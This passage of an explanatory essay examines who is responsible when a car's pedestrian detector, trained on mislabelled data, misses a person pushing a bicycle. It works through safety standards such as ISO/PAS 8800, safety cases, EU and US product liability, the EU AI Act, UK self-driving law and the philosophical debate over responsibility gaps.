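Safety standards deal mainly with roles. Carmakers combine three such standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, and requires a customer and its supplier to agree in writing who does which safety task. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton explains that such hazards exist because software can run on fault-free hardware, meet its specification and still be dangerous in traffic too complex for it.

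ISO 21448 divides the causes of these hazards into insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps or mistakes in what the developers asked for, and performance insufficiencies, which are limits on what the technology can do. Burton describes a Volvo system that had learned to recognise deer and elk but failed to handle kangaroos during tests in Australia in 2017. This was an insufficiency of specification if Volvo's requirements for Australia left out kangaroos, and a performance insufficiency if the requirements included them but the software still misjudged them.

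The case of the woman with the bicycle is harder to classify. The model performed badly by the carmaker's specification, which was right. But it did what the supplier had asked for in its summary, so if the summary counts as the specification, the fault is that the summary was insufficient. The two categories don't treat training data separately, so an engineer has to decide whose document counts as the specification before classifying the fault.

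ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, fills much of this gap. It covers risks from what ISO calls output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 dataset life cycle, from data requirements and design through safety analysis and validation to maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies this life cycle to perception systems and includes annotation among the steps that need safety analysis. After release, the firm has to keep monitoring the AI system and manage the risks this reveals.

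ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirement. For the pushed bicycle, the safety requirement might be to detect everyone on foot, including people pushing bicycles. The dataset requirement might be to label all such people as pedestrians and include 2,000 of them at dusk. A supplier engineer who followed the link from the carmaker's requirement would have found no matching rule in the labelling instructions.

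The document gives weaker guidance on how good the detector has to be. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself and a person must take over on request. Nolte and colleagues similarly criticize the document for requiring traceability from the vehicle to the AI component without explaining how to achieve it. A supplier could therefore follow every step for its dataset and still have no agreed limit on missed pedestrians. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

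These standards are not laws, but Nolte and colleagues point out that product-compliance laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, which can include standards. A carmaker that ignored ISO/PAS 8800 might have to explain to a court what it did instead.

### Giving each claim an owner

A safety case is one way to turn these general duties into tasks for particular firms. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say it consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Developers use it to show how they handled risks, regulators use it to check compliance before approval, and auditors use it to hold firms accountable across versions. If the firms also name an owner for each claim, the safety case records who must produce the evidence for that claim.

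| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every firm's instructions count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian | Comparison of the dated definition with the supplier's summary and the annotators' instructions | Carmaker |
| Development data: labels | At most 1% of pushed bicycles carry the wrong label | Random sample relabelled under the carmaker's definition | Labelling firm |
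| Development data: coverage | The training set includes enough pushed bicycles at dusk | Counts by light and distance, and test results for each group | Perception supplier |
| Run time | The car slows down when its estimates become unreliable | Monitor records and checks of a sample of trips | Carmaker, with model outputs from the supplier |

The second claim can be supported with few labels. If 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so 300 correct labels support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. But if the people checking the labels had used the supplier's summary, they would have marked all 300 correct when every one was wrong. The sample is evidence for the second claim only if the first holds, so the carmaker, as owner of the first claim, has to check it before relying on the sample.

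A contract that sets only an overall accuracy for labels can miss the same fault. Suppose the labelling firm promises that at least 99 per cent of 100,000 labels will be correct. If it labels all 500 pushed bicycles in the set wrongly and all the others correctly, overall accuracy is 99.5 per cent and the firm has met the contract. A separate error limit for pushed bicycles would catch the problem, as long as the contract also states whose definition applies.

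Lee and colleagues add that an outside supplier may update a model beyond the control of the firm using it. If the perception supplier did so after the carmaker finished its safety case, the evidence would describe a model no longer in the car. The contract therefore needs to require notice of any update and give the carmaker time to repeat its tests.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that anybody was careless. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor still governs older ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

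A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any recall. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as automatic emergency braking is, they also consider whether it failed to do so. The stage at which the fault arose isn't part of the test. A better later version is not enough on its own to make the earlier one defective, so a carmaker does not admit a defect by retraining its detector on corrected labels.

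The carmaker is liable for the whole car, including defective components that it chose to integrate. The perception supplier can also be liable, because software counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the Directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product manufacturer's instructions. That defence would fail here because the supplier dropped a correct rule, though it would probably succeed if the carmaker had told the supplier to treat people pushing bicycles as cyclists.

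A court would probably find that the Directive does not cover the labelling firm. A component can be intangible, but it has to be integrated into the product or inter-connected with it, and labels shape a model during training without becoming part of the car in any ordinary sense. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. If the Directive does not cover the firm, the woman could claim against it only under other national rules, such as negligence.

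She is unlikely to need that claim, because the Directive makes it easier to prove a case against the carmaker. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her case plausible, the carmaker must disclose the relevant evidence it has, subject to limits of proportionality and protection for trade secrets. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is proven, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

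In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the woman shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The carmaker can rebut this presumption, like the others. The presumption helps a claimant when records are missing, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. A carmaker can't hand over old label versions that its contractor deleted, but their loss doesn't necessarily defeat her claim.

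A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. But a new type of cargo bicycle might become common after a car is sold, and the car's detector might keep mistaking its riders for parked vans. If the carmaker controls the software, it can't use this defence where the defect comes from the software or from a missing safety update. It may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove that defence for some products.

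If the carmaker and the supplier are both liable for damage of €1 million, the woman can collect the whole sum from the carmaker without waiting for the firms to settle their dispute. The carmaker can then pursue the supplier for a share under national law, unless the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the carmaker had agreed to waive this right.

### Design or manufacture in American law

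In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and what a claimant must prove often depends on the type of defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary, distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. To prove a design defect, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In some states, the test is instead whether the product was less safe than consumers expect.

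A labelling error has features of both a manufacturing defect and a design defect. The carmaker intended the model to recognise people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, and the model departs from that intention, much as a bolt departs from its drawing when the foundry uses the wrong alloy. But the supplier chose the data and the quality checks as part of designing the model, and every car received an exact copy of the result. The argument for a design defect is probably stronger in court, because the fleet has no correctly made car to compare with the faulty one. Still, a foundry can also get every bolt wrong, so a fault in the whole fleet could be a manufacturing defect.

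If the court treats the error as a design defect, the woman could offer a detector trained on corrected labels as the alternative design. The parties would then dispute whether the extra label checking was reasonable at the time. A definition that was vague from the start fits only the design category, because there was no clear intention for the model to depart from. If a worker fitted a camera crookedly on one car, that is an ordinary manufacturing defect, even though it shows up as run-time uncertainty.

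The *Restatement* also lets a court infer a defect without identifying it, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not explain it. A car that drives into a visible person on a clear road might qualify, but one that hits somebody in thick fog would be a much harder case.

### The AI Act reaches cars indirectly

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before an accident, whereas compensation comes afterwards. Its data duties for high-risk systems, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, extend to all three stages to some degree. Providers must manage annotation and labelling, look for gaps in the data, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to represent, which concerns the specification. Their datasets must suit the setting where the system will work. The datasets must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors",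 so a single wrong label is not automatically a breach. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

These duties do not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves vehicles under their own safety legislation. The European Commission's *Article 109* instead requires future technical rules for approving vehicles to take the high-risk requirements "into account". This requirement has applied since 27 July 2026, but a carmaker's duties will depend on what those rules contain.

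Under the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU AI Act's data, logging and accuracy duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that need outside assessment as medical devices, including those used in medical imaging. The Commission may limit some of these duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, must comply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

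For systems under the full rules, the provider and its outside suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. This duty covers suppliers of services and processes as well as models, so it would probably include a firm that labels X-rays. The Digital Omnibus also made breaches punishable by fines. Providers could still delete logs before a lawsuit begins, because the Act's minimum retention period is six months, while the product liability rules normally allow claims for up to ten years after a product is first sold.

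### One answerable firm in Britain

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car may legally drive itself, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, must accept responsibility for how it drives. This avoids much of the argument over which stage was at fault. The car must keep meeting a test of safe and lawful driving in the places and conditions for which the government has authorised it. Official safety principles must aim for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for other duties, such as insuring it.

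Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act amends, the insurer compensates people injured in an accident that the vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect or trace it to a bad label. The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety rather than to assign blame, and makes it an offence for the authorised entity to withhold certain safety information. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

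### Whether anybody deserves the blame

Under these laws somebody has to pay, but philosophers have asked whether anybody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning in use can't predict what it will later do. Blaming the maker would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes little sense, so nobody is responsible.

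In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the specification. They describe a semantic gap between what developers intend and what they manage to specify, which grows as systems make more decisions in more complex environments. This can lead to a responsibility gap, where no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame, and a liability gap, where an injured person can't find anyone the law will hold liable.

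The case of the woman with the bicycle leaves little responsibility gap. The supplier's staff left out a rule they had been given, and a manager failed to act on a sensible question. The model had also stopped learning before the firm put it into the car, so Matthias's argument applies less directly. His argument is more convincing if the rule reached everyone, but two hundred annotators each made a few honest mistakes, the dataset had slightly too few dusk scenes and the evening was unusually dark. The woman is then injured even though nobody did anything seriously wrong.

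One reply to Matthias's argument is that a firm can be answerable for a result even if none of its staff are blameworthy. It can be required to explain what happened, pay the injured person and repair the system, and strict liability already works this way for ordinary products. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further, arguing that our existing ways of holding people responsible are varied enough to cope with such machines. The firm also knows more than Matthias's argument suggests. It can't predict which pedestrian its detector will miss, but it can estimate, for example, that the detector misses one in a thousand at dusk, and decide whether to let the car drive then. We can judge that decision without tracing the error to a training label.

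The reply is incomplete because an insurer can pay an injured person without anyone apologizing, and a firm that can pay for injuries cheaply may have little reason to prevent them. Answerability therefore fills the gap in liability better than the gap in moral responsibility, unless regulators can also stop a firm that keeps making the same mistake.

### When the faulty stage still matters

Once somebody has compensated the woman, the firms have to divide the cost. If the carmaker sues the supplier, much will depend on whether the carmaker's specification included the missing rule. The label history and the annotator's unanswered question would be much better evidence than Shapley shares.

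Negligence claims also need stage-level proof, because the claimant has to show that a particular firm owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. In English and American civil courts, causation usually has to be more likely than not. Retraining can help assess causation. In an earlier example, eight of ten networks trained on the old labels got an image wrong, compared with three of ten trained on corrected labels. If those proportions are exact, 100 training runs with the old labels would produce 80 errors, and repeating the same runs with the corrected labels would produce 30. The correction would therefore prevent at least 50 of the 80 errors (62.5 per cent), because at most 30 could remain. It could prevent at most 70 (87.5 per cent), because only 70 runs are right with the corrected labels.

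If the network in the car is typical of the 80, better labels would more likely than not have prevented its error. If five of the ten corrected networks had failed instead, the range would be 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, and the experiment wouldn't show whether prevention was more likely than not. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the proportions precisely. The court would still have to decide whether recognising the woman would have let the car stop in time, and whether a careful labelling firm would have caught the mistake.

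The right repair depends on which stage caused the error, regardless of who pays for it. A better camera won't help a model that learned to classify pedestrians as cyclists, and relabelling the training data won't help if something blocked the camera's view.
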